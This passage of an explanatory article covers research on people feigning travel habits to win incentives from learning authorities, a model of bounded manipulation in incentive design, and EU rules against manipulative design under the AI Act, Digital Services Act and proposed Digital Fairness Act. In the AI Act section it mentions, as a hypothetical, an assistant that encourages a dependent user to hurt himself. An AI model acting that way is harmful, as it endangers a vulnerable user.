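Earlier studies assumed that a habitual cyclist could claim to be a driver and be believed. In this model, the authority judges her by what she does, so she has to act like a driver. Suppose the authority pays drivers 90 pence for each day they cycle and pays habitual cyclists nothing, and cycling is worth £2 a day more to her than driving. If the authority believed whatever she said, she could cycle five days a week and collect £4.50. If it watches her choices and she has to drive on four of those days to pass as a driver, she loses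 £8 of enjoyment to earn 90 pence.

Araldo and colleagues split the benefit of pretending into the gain from better offers and the cost of making choices one doesn't like. They prove that in round *t* the gain is at most

*R* × √((*t* − 1) × *I*/2)

Here *R* is the difference in value to her between the best and worst offers, and *I* measures how much one choice reveals about which type of person she is. If *R* is 0.5, *I* is 0.02, and she loses at least 0.2 a round by pretending, then pretending can't bring her a net gain in any of the first 16 rounds. After that, the formula no longer rules out a net gain, but there may still not be one.

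A smaller *I* lowers the limit, so an authority that is slow to tell people apart is harder to fool. But it gives honest people less accurate offers in the meantime.

The researchers tested this in simulations based on records of travel choices in London, with incentives of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 for three types of traveller. Travellers did better by behaving honestly when the authority learned from their choices, and by pretending when it believed their claims. The model assumes that a person who pretends keeps to one false type. Someone might do better by acting like a driver for a month, collecting the higher payments until they ended, and then starting again.

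### When being manipulated helps

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) models a leader who sets incentives for a follower based on an estimate of the follower's private preference. The follower wants the estimate to be wrong in a particular direction, so he distorts his actions, at some loss to himself. The model limits this manipulation with a budget that caps the expected total of the squared distortions over *T* rounds.

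The leader's regret is its extra cost compared with knowing the preference from the start. For the best possible learning rule, and in the worst case, regret grows in proportion to

max(log *T*, min(budget, *T*))

Over 10,000 rounds, log *T* is about 9. A follower with a budget below 9 doesn't change the order of magnitude of the leader's regret, while one with a budget of 100 raises it to the order of 100. With a budget of 10,000 or more, the leader loses a fixed amount in every round and never learns to avoid the loss. The leader can achieve this rate with a simple rule based on the average of all past observations, without knowing the follower's budget.

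The paper also gives an example in which manipulation helps the leader. The leader estimates the preference with a cruder rule that uses only the latest observation, and the estimate averages 46% of the true value. The follower wants the leader to overestimate the preference threefold, so his distortions push the estimate up, towards the true value. With a budget of 0.0003 a round, the average estimate rises to 48%, and the leader's regret falls.

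The example shows that feigned habits don't always harm a system that learns from them, but the benefit is tiny. By the paper's formula, the leader's regret is 0.1461 a round without manipulation and 0.1457 with that budget. This 0.3% reduction is about the largest possible. Manipulation hurts the leader once the budget exceeds roughly 0.0012 a round, and a budget of 0.01 raises regret by 6%. The leader would gain far more by switching to the averaging rule, which brings regret per round close to zero when nobody manipulates.

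### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The distortion can be either the aim or the effect of the system, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it didn't intend it.

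Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that encourages a dependent user to hurt himself could meet this threshold, but an app that plays a sponsored show every morning to a commuter who mildly dislikes it almost certainly could not. An ordinary habit isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities either. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

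Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not significant harm results. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the act. One was the deceptive design of its blue checkmark, which suggested that X had verified an account when anyone could buy the checkmark.

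Article 25 covers only online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices or data protection (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close these gaps. It would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative design to every trader with an online interface, list designs that are always illegal, and let the Commission update the list without a new law.

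According to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, the Commission found manipulative tactics on more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps and put the cost to consumers at €10.3 billion a year. The proposal would also let people turn off features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. This could help the commuter more than a ban would, because she wouldn't have to prove that the app had harmed her before she could stop it from choosing her next programme.

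The rules on personalisation are narrower. The proposal would bar traders from using profiling to target advertisements at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and from using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health data, to target advertisements at anyone. It would also bar them from personalising prices in ways likely to harm people they know to be minors or vulnerable. But it doesn't oblige them to collect more data to identify vulnerable people, so a company may avoid the ban by not finding out who is vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also points out that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the proposal's article on personalised advertising does not include.

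For large cases that affect consumers across the EU, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. If the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were 5%, the expected fine would be €30 million, and a manipulative design that brought in €50 million would still be profitable. To deter it, the Commission would have to raise that chance above 8.3%, or make the company give up the profits from the design as well as pay the fine.

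The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on the proposal's text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope, its coherence and how well it would protect people in practice. They leave open whether the proposal would do enough about personalised prices and AI agents.
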